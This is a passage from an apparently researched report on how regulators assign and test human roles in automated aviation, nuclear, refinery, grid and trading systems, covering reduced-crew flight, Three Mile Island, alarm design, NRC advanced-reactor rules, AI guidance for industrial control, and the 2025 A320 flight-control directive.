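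A solo segment would last 120 to 150 minutes. It could begin only if the autopilot was engaged, there were no significant faults and no bad weather was expected. The two pilots would first have to brief each other on the aircraft, the route and the emergency procedures. If a serious problem arose, the lone pilot would wake the other. The nearest existing practice is "controlled rest", in which one pilot may nap for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to recover.

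The researchers used an A320 simulator for an experiment on fatigue, boredom and waking up, and an A350 simulator for one on failures and emergencies. In the A320 experiment, the lone pilots rated their workload as comfortable or lower and said they were bored throughout. Four-fifths of the crews reported high fatigue, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep. Bainbridge expected monitoring to fail in these conditions.

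A complex system failure in the A350 could give the lone pilot a very high workload, though the workload varied greatly between crews. During a passenger's medical emergency, pilots who called their colleague early had less to do than those who waited. One pilot chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the second pilot returned. Almost all participants worried about losing this kind of cross-check. The researchers found no technology or procedure that could replace it for every decision.

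Waking the second pilot doesn't restore a full crew at once. Sleep inertia, the impaired thinking that follows waking, can last up to 35 minutes. The experimental procedure barred the woken pilot from acting or taking part in decisions for 15 minutes, and most participants found this hard to obey, particularly when that pilot was the captain. If the cabin suddenly lost pressure at 35,000 feet, a sleeping pilot would have about 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness in which to wake, understand the problem and put on a mask.

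One result in the concept's favour was that crews in the A320 handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted solo segment as in normal flight. But the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire started, so the experiment did not test the worst case.

The lone pilot might also become ill or fall asleep without anyone noticing. In a 1971 simulation that Rutten and colleagues cite, a fellow pilot took 90 seconds on average to detect subtle incapacitation. If cabin crew checked every 15 minutes, the average delay would be seven and a half minutes. Cargo flights may have no cabin crew. Cameras, eye trackers and heart monitors did not yet match a human colleague at detecting incapacitation.

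The project also surveyed European pilots, who reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours. At that rate, it would affect about one in 200 solo segments of 150 minutes. This figure is rough because the survey did not define the term and the answers probably include ordinary tiredness, although tiredness matters more when nobody else is awake.

Toilet breaks were also a difficulty. The lone pilot would have to stay strapped in for up to two and a half hours, but healthy pilots average only a little over two hours between toilet visits.

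The researchers concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated", but they did not show that eMCO would be dangerous. The A320 experiment had few participants, so it could easily have missed moderate effects in either direction. Manufacturers also did not disclose details of the systems they were developing to support the lone pilot, so the researchers could not judge how well those systems would work. They mainly showed that eMCO is unsafe to approve with present cockpits, and that the missing evidence has to come from the manufacturers.

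EASA accepted the finding and redirected its rulemaking towards "smart cockpit" technology, such as alertness monitoring, in aircraft with two pilots. Starting with two-pilot aircraft is sensible because a monitor that misses a drowsy pilot does little harm while a second pilot is present, and the airline can find out how often the monitor misses one.

### Whose interests the proposals serve

In 2021 Reuters reported that Airbus and Cathay Pacific were working on reduced crews for the A350. Manufacturers argue that cruise is the quietest part of the flight, that modern systems already do most of the work, and that new ones can help a lone pilot diagnose faults. Another argument is that pilots who sleep during cruise may be more alert for the landing, though the European research could not establish whether they would be.

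An aircraft would be worth more to an airline if two pilots could fly it on routes that now need three or four. But Rutten and colleagues expected little economic benefit, because they assumed that the legal limits on pilots' working hours would stay the same. Under those limits, airlines would pay for new equipment and training but save little. The savings depend on longer duty periods, which would need much better evidence on fatigue than anyone has produced.

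Pilot unions oppose the idea. In *The Dangers of Single-Pilot Operations* (2019), the American union ALPA argued that a second pilot catches errors, shares the work of an emergency and takes over from a sick colleague. Unions also fear that eMCO is a step towards flying with one pilot throughout, which EASA's project examined as a possible later stage. Their opposition by itself proves little because their members' jobs are at stake, but the European researchers, who had no such stake, found the same weaknesses in cross-checking and in handling incapacitation. The unions' argument is weaker against the smart cockpit itself, which could help two pilots as well as one.

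### When the machine takes over

In some small aircraft, the automation is the backup for the pilot, which reverses the usual arrangement. Garmin's Emergency Autoland chooses an airport, flies there, lands and stops. According to the FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview*, a pilot or passenger can start it with a button. It also starts by itself if the pilot fails to respond after erratic flying or after an automatic emergency descent.

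According to The Air Current, an aviation news service, Garmin's automatic landing system was inspired by a 1999 accident in which a Learjet lost cabin pressure and flew on for hours with an unconscious crew before crashing. Airliners that land automatically in fog need two or three sets of critical equipment and a runway equipped for such landings. Garmin considered this too expensive for small aircraft and persuaded the FAA and EASA to accept lower reliability, on the grounds that a flight without a working pilot would probably crash anyway.

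The reasoning is sound as long as the pilot really is incapacitated. If the system failed once in 1,000 landings, it would save almost everyone whose pilot had collapsed, but for a healthy crew it would be far more dangerous than landing by hand.

The first real use tested this assumption. On 20 December 2025 a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The system took over, announced "pilot incapacitation" by radio and landed near Denver. Both pilots were conscious and wearing oxygen masks. According to the operating company, quoted in AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025), the pilots left the system engaged because they faced cloud, ice, mountains and an unexplained fault, and they were ready to take over.

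That is a defensible decision in a bad situation, but the pilots were supervising a system that Garmin had designed for people who could do nothing. They could not change radio frequency without cancelling the landing. The flight manual supplement restricts the system to emergencies caused by incapacitation. According to The Air Current, it does not mention that the system cannot abandon a landing and try again. The system also cannot detect other traffic, check whether a runway is closed or follow a controller's instructions. A conscious pilot would need to know these limits to decide when to intervene.

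Garmin is now reconsidering some of its assumptions, and the FAA said it was investigating. Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, still counts only one recorded activation outside testing. That success is welcome, but we can infer almost nothing about the failure rate from one case.

### The end of an exemption for single pilots

Some older Cessna Citation business jets need two pilots, while closely related models can fly with one if they have the right equipment. This is because the FAA certified the first group under its rules for airliners and the second under those for small aircraft. From 1984 it granted exemptions that let one pilot fly the two-pilot models, partly because no data specifically showed that this would reduce safety. For extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), EASA instead required evidence that flying with fewer pilots would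 not reduce safety.

The FAA ended the policy in September 2026. Its *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026) describes incomplete records, training in unsuitable devices and improper checks by examiners, some of whom falsified records. Thirteen of 14 exemption holders in one category of training provider had lost their exemption or failed to get it extended. The pilot in a May 2025 crash that killed all six people on board had received an improper check six months before, though investigators had not yet determined the cause of the crash.

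Another flaw in the arrangement was that training companies held the exemptions, while the pilots who relied on them flew elsewhere and had no further contact with the companies. A pilot might therefore not know that the exemption had ended.

The accident statistics are less conclusive. Over 18 years, the two-pilot models flown by one pilot had about twice as many accidents per aircraft as the Citations certified for one pilot. This suggests that the exemption did not provide equivalent safety. The comparison does not show how much a second pilot would have helped, since both groups had only one, and it does not account for hours flown. AIN's *Bedford Agrees To Continue Cessna Citation Single-pilot Discussion* (2026) reports a different comparison by the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, who said that the accident record under the exemption was more than twice that of two-pilot operations.

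*Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions* (Ryan, 2026) reports that business-aviation groups asked the FAA to release its data, objected that the decision punished pilots who had followed the rules, and proposed allowing single-pilot flying again with approved modifications and training. Bedford agreed in October to keep talking. The failures of training and record-keeping justify ending the old arrangement, even if the accident figures do not show whether a better one could work.

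### A test for any human role

A regulator can examine any role that a safety case gives to a person by asking about time, information, skill and authority.

| Requirement | Question | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Can a slow but competent operator act before the harm is unavoidable? | Response times of operators who did not expect the fault |
| Information | Can the operator tell what is wrong and what the automation is doing? | Trials that reproduce the whole fault, with every alert it causes |
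| Skill | Has the operator practised this task recently, including in unfamiliar forms? | Performance of ordinary operators, not test pilots |
| Authority | Can the operator overrule the machine, and do the rules and the employer allow it? | Working controls and written permission to use them |

A role must meet all four conditions. A pilot who is asleep when the cabin loses pressure may fail the test simply because there is too little time to respond. The Air France co-pilots had full authority over their aircraft but lacked practice and clear information. The test also works outside aviation. Citigroup's trader had the time and power to stop, but the display showed the figure he or she expected. Knight's staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect the router.

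If pilots cannot perform a role well enough, the designer can improve the equipment or training, or give the task to a machine. Otherwise, the safety case should not rely on the pilots to perform it. Succeeding most of the time may not be enough. Suppose a fault occurs once in 100,000 flight hours, the limit for a major failure condition, and one crew in 20 responds too late and crashes. The result is a crash every two million hours, 500 times the limit for catastrophic failures. To meet that limit, no more than one crew in 10,000 could fail. By the rule used for software tests, showing this with 95 per cent confidence would require testing about 30,000 surprised crews in a simulator without a failure.

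## Staffing control rooms and designing alarms

Operators in the control rooms of nuclear reactors, refineries and electricity grids work in shifts around the clock and seldom see the equipment they supervise. They learn its condition almost entirely from instruments and alarms, and have few other ways to check it if these are misleading. Regulators are therefore concerned with the displays as well as the operators.

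### Who may run the controls

American rules for the three industries differ most in who decides that an operator is competent.

| | Conventional nuclear reactors | Chemical plants and refineries | High-voltage grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves operators | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses each one after a written examination and an operating test | The employer | NERC, the industry's reliability body, certifies each one after an examination |
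| Smallest crew | Two operators and two senior operators for a single running reactor | No set number | No set number, but certified operators must fill the main real-time posts |
| Continued training | Requalification at least every two years, with an operating test each year | Refresher at least every three years | Continuing education in each three-year period |

An operator's NRC licence covers a particular plant. To keep it active, the operator has to work at least five 12-hour shifts or seven 8-hour shifts every quarter, which should slow the loss of skill that Bainbridge described.

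The process-safety standard requires written procedures for each phase of running a plant, including emergency shutdown, but lets the owner decide the size of the crew. In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) asks owners to show that their smallest crew could detect, diagnose and recover from the main accidents the site might have. The process-safety standard is less strict than the NRC's rules partly because of the number and variety of plants it covers. The NRC oversees fewer than 100 power reactors of a few basic types, while the standard applies to thousands of plants with very different chemistry, so a federal examination for each would be hard to set.

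### Three Mile Island

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, pumps stopped supplying water to the steam generators of Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Within about eight seconds, pressure in the reactor rose, a relief valve opened and the reactor shut down automatically. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so its core must stay covered with water. The relief valve should have closed as the pressure fell, but it stuck open and the cooling water began to escape.

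A light on the control panel showed only whether the valve was receiving the electrical signal to open. When the light went out, the operators concluded that the valve had closed.

After two minutes the low pressure automatically started the emergency injection pumps, which forced about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the reactor. This was the correct response. But the operators were watching the water level in the pressuriser, a tank that controls the reactor's pressure, and that level was rising because steam forming in the reactor was pushing water up towards the open valve. The plant had no instrument that measured the water over the core. The operators had learned in training never to let the pressuriser fill completely, because they would then lose control of the pressure. About two and a half minutes after injection began, they shut off one pump and cut the flow to less than 100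 gallons a minute.

More than 100 alarms sounded in the first few minutes, and the printer that recorded them fell more than two hours behind. At 6.22 the staff finally closed a backup valve and stopped the leak. By the time they had restored steady cooling, about half the core had melted. Little radiation escaped, and most studies have found no clear effect on public health.

A presidential commission under the mathematician John Kemeny concluded that the accident at Three Mile Island would have been minor if the operators had kept injecting emergency cooling water. They had full authority over the plant and more than two hours to act, but their information was wrong and their training had not prepared them for the fault. The manufacturer's simulator could not then reproduce a rising pressuriser level with falling pressure. Operators at Davis-Besse in Ohio had made the same mistake in 1977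 without serious damage. Engineers at the manufacturer had urged the company to issue clearer instructions, but none reached Three Mile Island.

The NRC responded by requiring plants, among other changes, to install direct indicators of relief-valve position, add a display of the few readings that matter most for safety, and review the design of their control rooms. Plants also had to keep an engineer, the shift technical advisor, on hand to help the crew diagnose faults. The NRC set the minimum crews in the table and, in 1987, made simulators part of the operating test. Perhaps the best reform was to the emergency procedures, which had required operators to identify the accident before finding the matching instructions. The new procedures start from symptoms such as temperature and pressure, so operators can protect the core before they know what has gone wrong.

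Unplanned shutdowns at American reactors fell from several per reactor each year in the early 1980s to less than one by the late 1990s. The industry also improved its maintenance and began inspecting its own plants in the same period, so operator training and control-room design account for only part of the decline.

### Milford Haven and the number of alarms

On Sunday 24 July 1994, a thunderstorm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven, in Wales. According to *Explosion et incendies Raffinerie Texaco*, a Belgian government note by Direction risques chimiques, staff shut down every unit but one during the morning. In that unit, a low liquid level had caused several valves to close. When the level recovered, one valve stayed shut although the control room showed it as open, and liquid overfilled the upstream vessels for hours.

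The operators eventually tried to vent the excess to the flare, the stack where a refinery burns off unwanted gas. The flare system could not handle the load, and a pipe weakened by corrosion broke. Roughly 20 tonnes of liquid and vapour escaped and exploded. Process Engineering's *Luck helped mitigate Texaco fire* reports 26 injuries and a £48 million rebuilding bill, and notes that many more people would have been on site on a weekday.

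As at Three Mile Island, a valve was not in the position shown on the panel. This time, however, the operators could have found the problem by simply comparing the flow into the unit with the flow out, and they had hours to do so. According to HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, they did not because the control screens gave no overview of the process and there were too many alarms to respond to effectively. HSE also criticised the attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down.

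The lesson IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, draws is that a plant should have no more alarms than its operator can monitor effectively, and that each alarm should have a documented response. HSE commissioned a survey of alarm systems after the accident, and in 1999 EEMUA, an association of companies that own industrial plants, published the guide that became the usual reference. An American standard, ISA-18.2, followed in 2009, and an international one, IEC 62682, in 2014.

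EEMUA's benchmark for normal running is an average of no more than one alarm per operator every ten minutes, or 144 a day. After a major upset, it considers fewer than ten alarms in the first ten minutes manageable and 20 to 100 hard to cope with. If there are more than 100, operators will very probably stop using the alarms. At Three Mile Island, operators faced more than 100 alarms within minutes, a rate well over 100 times the benchmark for normal running.

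The benchmark is hard to meet even when each alarm is rare. In a plant with 2,000 alarms that each sound once a fortnight, the operator gets about 143 a day. Engineers reduce the number by reviewing every alarm and removing those that require no action from the operator. They also suppress alarms that follow from another, such as a low-flow alarm for a pump whose stop alarm has already sounded. This work takes months on a large plant, and a wrongly suppressed alarm could hide a real fault.

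The benchmarks rest more on operators' experience than on experiments, but they agree reasonably well with nuclear engineers' estimates of human error. In a 1983 handbook for the NRC, Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann estimated that an operator would fail to act on a single alarm about once in 10,000 times. The operator would miss, on average, one in 20 alarms if ten sounded together, one in ten if 11 to 15 did, and one in four if more than 40 did. These estimates are also expert judgements, but they show how steeply performance might fall.

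The chemical reactor calculation in an earlier section assumed that operators miss one alarm in ten. By Swain and Guttmann's figures, this is cautious for an isolated alarm and about right when a dozen sound together. In an alarm flood, one in four would be more realistic, and the reactor would then need a trip two and a half times as reliable. An analyst who gives operators credit for responding to an alarm should therefore consider what other alarms will be sounding at the time.

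### The blackout of August 2003

Too few alarms can be as dangerous as too many. Shortly after 2.14 p.m. on 14 August 2003, a programming fault stopped the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company. The operators got no warning that it had failed. Their screens still displayed readings, and they took the lack of alarms to mean that the grid was healthy.

Between 3.05 and 3.41 three major power lines sagged into overgrown trees and disconnected. Other companies phoned to report trouble, but the operators saw no alarms and doubted the reports. FirstEnergy's computer staff knew that the servers had failed and restarted them, but did not check with the operators that the alarms were working again. The regional coordinator, which should have provided a second check, was without its own analysis tool because an engineer had forgotten to set it to run automatically again.

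At 4.06 a fourth line disconnected, and within about seven minutes the failure had spread across the north-eastern United States and Ontario. About 50 million people lost power. The American and Canadian governments' joint investigation found that cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the fourth line disconnected, about 2.4 per cent of the 61,800 megawatts lost in the blackout, might have prevented it. The operators had the authority to do this and almost two hours to act after the alarms failed, but they did not know that they needed to.

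NERC's reliability standards were voluntary at the time. Congress changed that in 2005, and the first mandatory standards took effect in June 2007. They required companies to staff the main control posts with certified operators, and companies that broke them could now be fined. In early 2004, NERC had also called for each operator to get at least five days of emergency training a year, using realistic simulations.

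Training might have made FirstEnergy's operators take the telephone calls more seriously, but it would not have shown them that their alarms had failed. The direct remedy is a separate monitor that alerts operators when the alarm software stops sending a regular signal. The technology is old and cheap, yet NERC's standard requiring such a monitor did not take effect until April 2018.

### Overriding protection

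Three Mile Island is the classic case for preventing operators from overriding automatic safety systems. The core would have survived if operators had been unable to reduce the injection of emergency cooling water. At Chernobyl in April 1986, operators disabled several automatic protections to carry out a test, although a later international review gave more weight to the reactor's design as a cause of the accident.

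The argument for letting operators override automation is that designers can't foresee everything and sensors can fail. The day before the first 737 MAX crash, a Lion Air crew landed safely by cutting off the power that MCAS was using. In a nuclear reactor, emergency water injection can also do harm if it continues too long, because cold water at high pressure strains the reactor vessel.

The June 1985 accident at Davis-Besse supports both sides. An operator pressed the wrong two buttons and cut off the emergency water supply to both steam generators, and then the pumps failed. Colleagues ran to the equipment rooms, opened valves by hand and restored the flow before the core suffered any damage.

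Most regimes now restrict overrides without banning them. After Three Mile Island, procedures let operators reduce emergency coolant injection only once temperature, pressure and water level all met set conditions. In the process industries, under IEC 61511, staff should get authorisation before bypassing a trip, and the bypass should be visible to operators. Airbus's fly-by-wire computers normally block commands that would stall the aircraft, while Boeing's resist such commands but let a pilot override them by pulling hard enough.

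American law also lets nuclear operators break the rules of their licence in an emergency. For new reactors, eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* allows this if the action is immediately needed to protect the public and no adequate action within the rules is immediately apparent. A senior operator, or the equivalent at a plant with simpler staffing, must approve the action first.

The time since an emergency began is probably the best guide to whether to lock operators out. British nuclear inspectors generally expect safety systems to need no human help for the first 30 minutes, whereas the crew at Three Mile Island intervened within five minutes. A lock-out is easiest to justify in that early period, when the operators know least. It is also easier to justify where a false shutdown costs only money. Later, or where the automatic action could itself cause damage, the operators may well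 know more than the designer did.

### Reactors that need fewer operators

Some companies want to build small reactors that would cool themselves after a fault without pumps or people. Conventional staffing rules would be a heavy burden on these companies. Filling one post around the clock takes about five people, so a crew of four requires about 20. Twenty operators would be one per 50 megawatts at a 1,000-megawatt plant, but four per megawatt at a 5-megawatt plant. *Part 53*, by the Breakthrough Institute, which supports nuclear power, argues that operator rules written for large plants can become a main driver of cost.

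The NRC has responded with Part 53, an optional new set of licensing rules that took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors and proposes streamlined path*. The NRC still licenses operators individually at plants that depend on people to control an accident. Other plants may use "generally licensed" operators, who qualify through an NRC-approved training and examination programme instead of receiving individual licences. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Cessation of individual applicability* (2026), the general licence lapses when a person leaves a job that may involve the controls.

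The designer has to show a good deal in return. Under eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities*, a plant qualifies only if:

- it meets its safety limits without relying on human action to control an accident;
- the assessment of its risks confirms this for each event analysed;
- no function required for safety depends on a person;
- no credible human mistake can disable its safety features, and no equipment failure would credibly require someone to operate them by hand;
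- no important human action is needed even as an additional layer of defence.

The fourth condition is the most demanding because it covers operators doing the wrong thing as well as failing to act. A reactor with Three Mile Island's injection system would not meet it, because the operators there disabled that safety system while it was working.

Part 53 does not allow a reactor without an operator. eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* requires enough generally licensed operators to monitor every fuelled reactor continually, and they must be able to shut it down at once "from their location". This wording could allow a control room away from the reactor, and Pillsbury, a law firm, reads the rule as allowing some remote operation and smaller staffs. The design must also display the actual position of important relief valves and show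 automatically when someone has bypassed a safety system. Part 53 loosens the shift technical advisor requirement to a duty to make engineering expertise available to the shift.

A second set of rules, Part 57, would go further for the smallest reactors. NRC's *Proposed Part 57* would let applicants include features for remote or autonomous operation, and Power Magazine reports that one licensed operator might oversee a whole fleet. The NRC published the proposal in May 2026. A presidential order required a final rule by 23 November, according to NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026). The agency had not finalised Part 57 by late October, when it completed a different rule. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) called that rule the first major change to the agency's reactor regulations under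 the order. The NRC is also revising Part 55, the existing rules on operators' licences.

The main risk is that the safety analysis could be wrong about a design with little operating history. An operator who has never had to act would then be a poor last defence. The American Nuclear Society's *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation* notes that such operators would have few physical cues and would depend entirely on their displays. In a fleet, identical reactors may share a fault, and one person could receive alarms from all of them at once. Part 53's conditions are strict enough to keep this risk low for a single reactor, but the NRC should ask for evidence from simulator tests in which the whole fleet is in trouble before it lets one person supervise many reactors.

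### AI in the control room

The most relevant official guidance is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which nine security agencies from seven countries, including the American cybersecurity agency CISA, issued in December 2025. Operational technology is the equipment that monitors and controls physical processes. The guidance is voluntary and mainly covers machine learning and large language models, the technology behind chatbots. It warns that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plants.

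The agencies warn that AI may raise false alarms that distract operators or cause needless shutdowns. Operators who rely on it may also miss a danger that the AI has missed, and may lose the skill to run the plant by hand. The agencies recommend training operators to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses. In *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector*, Verma and Williams (2025) raise the same concern about lost skills in nuclear plants and report few concrete measures to govern AI there.

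CISA and its partners also tell companies to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose an AI system checks 1,000 pumps a day, one of which is developing a fault. If it detects 99 per cent of faults and wrongly flags 1 per cent of sound pumps, it will produce about ten false alarms for each real one. Operators would soon learn to ignore the alarms, as Citigroup's traders did with their pop-ups, even though the supplier could truthfully advertise 99 per cent accuracy.

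The agencies want a person involved in decisions when AI controls equipment directly, but they acknowledge that a problem can escalate before operators notice it. Human approval is a good safeguard when the AI recommends replacing a bearing next month, but a much weaker one when it moves a valve every second, because the operator can at best notice a bad trend. The agencies' other recommendations matter more for such fast control. They advise setting safe limits on what the AI may do, and reverting to conventional automation or manual control if its performance falls below a threshold. Companies would have to keep reviewing those limits, because a model can become less accurate when the plant's process changes, even if nobody has changed the software.

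## Changing approved systems and learning from accidents

Approval covers one version of a system. An airliner design may stay in production for half a century while its maker fits new engines, a longer fuselage and new software, and regulators tighten the rules for new designs. Someone therefore has to decide which rules a modified system must meet, and someone has to find and correct the faults that the original approval missed.

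### Which rules a modified aircraft must meet

Until the early 1940s, an American manufacturer had to apply for a new type certificate even to offer a different engine, and the modified aircraft had to meet the standards then in force. According to the FAA, this was not an unreasonable burden at the time because the standards changed slowly. The agency's predecessor later required a new certificate only for quite extensive changes. By 1997 the FAA had recognized the drawback that a manufacturer could amend one certificate many times, changing little each time, and end up with an aircraft substantially different from the original.

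In 2000 the FAA responded with the changed product rule, which sorts design changes by size.

| Size of change | What the manufacturer must do |
|---|---|
| Substantial: so extensive that nearly all the evidence of compliance needs re-examining | Apply for a new type certificate and meet current rules for the whole aircraft |
| Significant: alters the general configuration or principles of construction, or invalidates the assumptions used for certification | Meet current rules for the change and the areas it affects, unless this would be impractical or add little to safety |
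| Not significant | May use earlier rules |

The classification determines which rules apply to a change, but the change is checked regardless. The rule originally required the whole changed product to comply. The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2012) narrowed this requirement to the change and the areas it affects.

Keeping the old rules for unchanged parts can help safety. If an airline had to have the wing recertified before fitting a better warning system, it would probably keep the old system. But the same concession gives manufacturers a reason to keep modifying old designs. They avoid much of the cost of redesign and testing, and their customers may save on pilot training. This helps explain why Boeing developed the 737 MAX from an aircraft certified in 1967.

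### The unfinished revision

After the MAX crashes, Congress told the FAA to review the changed product rule. *Changed Product Rule Recommendations* (2022), by the IAWG, a working group of aviation authorities, proposed changes to both the rule and its guidance. One proposal was to judge whether a change is substantial by comparing the result with a reference design, which need not be the version the manufacturer is modifying. If a manufacturer raised an aircraft's weight by 9 per cent four times, no single step would look large, but comparing the final aircraft with a fixed reference, such as the first version, would show the total increase of 41 per cent.

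An industry committee advising the FAA generally opposed a separate reference, according to the FAA's *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Final Report* (2024). It argued that the test should be how much evidence needs re-examining, which a percentage measures badly. Airbus, for example, increased the weight and thrust of its A320 family by about 30 per cent without changing the airframe or systems, except to lengthen the fuselage. The committee drafted the change anyway, but also proposed sometimes letting manufacturers get a later version approved as an additional reference. That would restart the count, so the protection would depend on how readily the FAA approved such references.

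The FAA's *Changed Product Rule (CPR) Aviation Rulemaking Committee (ARC) Addendum to Final Report* (8 July 2026), the committee's last advice, includes examples for helicopters. Cutting the crew for instrument flight from two pilots to one would be significant, because it changes the workload. Updating cockpit software usually would not be, since such changes "generally do not introduce new aircraft level hazards". Adding an emergency landing system would not be significant either, on the assumption that it operates only when the pilot is incapacitated. That assumption failed in an aeroplane in December 2025, when a King Air crew who were conscious left Garmin's system engaged.

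The committee also wants the FAA to stop considering later rule changes when it decides whether a design change is significant. This would make its decisions more predictable, but the FAA would no longer consider how outdated the original rules had become, which is the main reason to worry about a very old design.

All 23 voting members represented manufacturers or trade associations, and none opposed the addendum. Regulators attended as observers, and no airline or pilots' union had a vote. The members know the rule well, but their agreement is weak evidence that the proposals would protect passengers.

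Broderick's *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update* reported that the FAA aimed to finish the update by the end of 2025. The FAA's *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Extension Charter* (2026) instead extended the committee's work until July 2026. The FAA's *Recently Published Rulemaking Documents* lists no proposal on the subject from July to mid-September. Manufacturers are still working under the old rule nearly six years after Congress acted.

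### Changing plants and trading programs

The temporary pipe that failed at Flixborough in 1974 was a design change. Engineers had removed a cracked reactor and used the pipe to connect the reactors on either side of it. They drew the pipe in chalk on the workshop floor and did not calculate the forces on the whole assembly.

The American process-safety standard requires a written procedure for any change to chemicals, equipment, technology or operating methods, including temporary changes. Before making the change, the owner must consider its technical basis, its effect on safety, how long it will last and who must authorise it. Workers must receive training before the plant restarts. The procedure does not apply to a "replacement in kind", and owners can misuse this exception. For example, they may treat a new valve as a replacement in kind because it fits the same pipe and carries the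 same pressure rating, even though it closes more slowly than an automatic shutdown requires.

No outside body has to approve such a change at a chemical plant. A nuclear plant's licence holder needs the NRC's approval before making some changes, such as one that would more than minimally increase the likelihood of an accident or make a new type of accident possible. This test, based on risk, suits software better than one based on the size of a change, because changing a single line of code can create a new hazard.

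The EU regulation RTS 6 requires trading firms to introduce algorithms in stages. Before deploying an algorithm, a firm must limit the number of securities the algorithm trades, the size and number of its orders, the positions it can build up and the number of venues it uses. A designated person must also review any material change to the live system. If a firm gives a new version 1 per cent of its usual position limit for a week, a fault that appears in that week can cost about a hundredth of what it would at full scale. A staged start cannot reveal a fault that appears only with large orders.

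Firms can also return to the previous version if the new one malfunctions. This is safe only if the old version still works with everything else that has changed, which was not the case at Knight.

### From a report to a binding order

Aviation's process for correcting faults in service has more steps, starting with mandatory reports. American manufacturers must report specified failures to the FAA, generally within 24 hours of determining that one has occurred. In Europe, pilots, mechanics and controllers have 72 hours to report an event that might endanger an aircraft.

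Reports can still fail to reach safety investigators. The Swedish accident investigator SHK (2024) examined an aircraft that pitched up sharply just after lift-off because of a flight-control fault. It found that nobody had told the safety investigators in the countries concerned about several similar events. SHK called this a systemic issue but expected EASA's measures to improve the process.

An investigator separate from the regulator examines serious events. Under the international convention on civil aviation, the sole purpose of the investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability. In the United States, Congress took the NTSB out of the Transportation Department in the 1970s so that it could freely criticise the department, which includes the FAA. Litigants may not use the board's report on the cause of an accident as evidence in a claim for damages.

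The NTSB still depends on the companies it investigates. It lets manufacturers, airlines and unions join investigations as parties because they know the equipment, though it writes the conclusions itself. The arrangement gives investigators expertise quickly, but a company can emphasise evidence that shifts blame away from itself.

The board can only recommend changes. The Transportation Department must reply within 90 days but may refuse, and it must weigh costs that the board need not consider. The regulator can make changes mandatory by issuing an airworthiness directive, an order to correct an unsafe condition in every aircraft of a given design. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), like any other European directive, prohibits anyone from operating an affected aircraft without complying with the order, unless the authorities agree otherwise.

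### The A320 action of November 2025

A regulator can act before investigators finish their work. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 was cruising in smooth air from Cancun to Newark when its nose dropped without a command. The crew diverted to Tampa. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent archive of NTSB records, lists an altitude loss of about 100 feet and 22 minor injuries among the 124 people on board.

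Suspicion fell on the elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which control the aircraft in pitch and roll. Their maker, Thales, examined them in France with NTSB investigators present. Airbus' *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), an alert to airlines, identified one combination of hardware and software, ELAC B with version L104, as vulnerable to solar flares.

According to Airbus, the fault could in the worst case move the elevator without a command and overload the aircraft's structure.

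| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 October 2025 | The JetBlue aircraft pitches down |
| 31 October | The NTSB opens its investigation |
| 28 November | Airbus alerts airlines, and EASA and the FAA issue emergency directives |
| 29 November, 23.59 UTC | EASA's directive takes effect |
| 1 December | Fewer than 100 aircraft still need the correction |
| 5 January 2026 | The FAA publishes its directive and invites comments |
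| 8 July 2026 | EASA issues a replacement directive |

EASA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2025-0268-E* (2025) required airlines to correct each affected aircraft before its next flight. The only exception allowed up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where mechanics could do the work. The fix was to return to the previous software, L103+, which mechanics could load into many of the computers, but ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* reports that older aircraft needed new hardware. Airbus (2025) said around 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected.

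The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covers an estimated 2,007 American aircraft, of which about 550 might need the correction. The agency estimated that each correction would take three hours of work and cost $255, for a total of $140,250. This excludes the cost of parts, for which the FAA had no figures, and of cancelled flights.

The authorities acted before anyone had established the cause. Airbus (2025) said that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls.

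The summary by BEA, the French investigator, *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, is based on the American notification and does not mention radiation. It reports that the nose dropped for four or five seconds, probably during a handover from one ELAC to another. Three passengers suing JetBlue, Airbus and Thales cite this difference, according to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*. The two accounts may be compatible, since corrupted data could have caused the handover, but the NTSB has not yet settled the question.

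Acting early was still right. If 6,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year, aviation's limit for catastrophic failure conditions allows about one such failure across the fleet every 55 years. One upset that might have been far worse, soon after a software update, was good reason to doubt that the update met the limit. The correction was also unusually easy, because airlines knew which software version each aircraft carried and the previous version was already certified.

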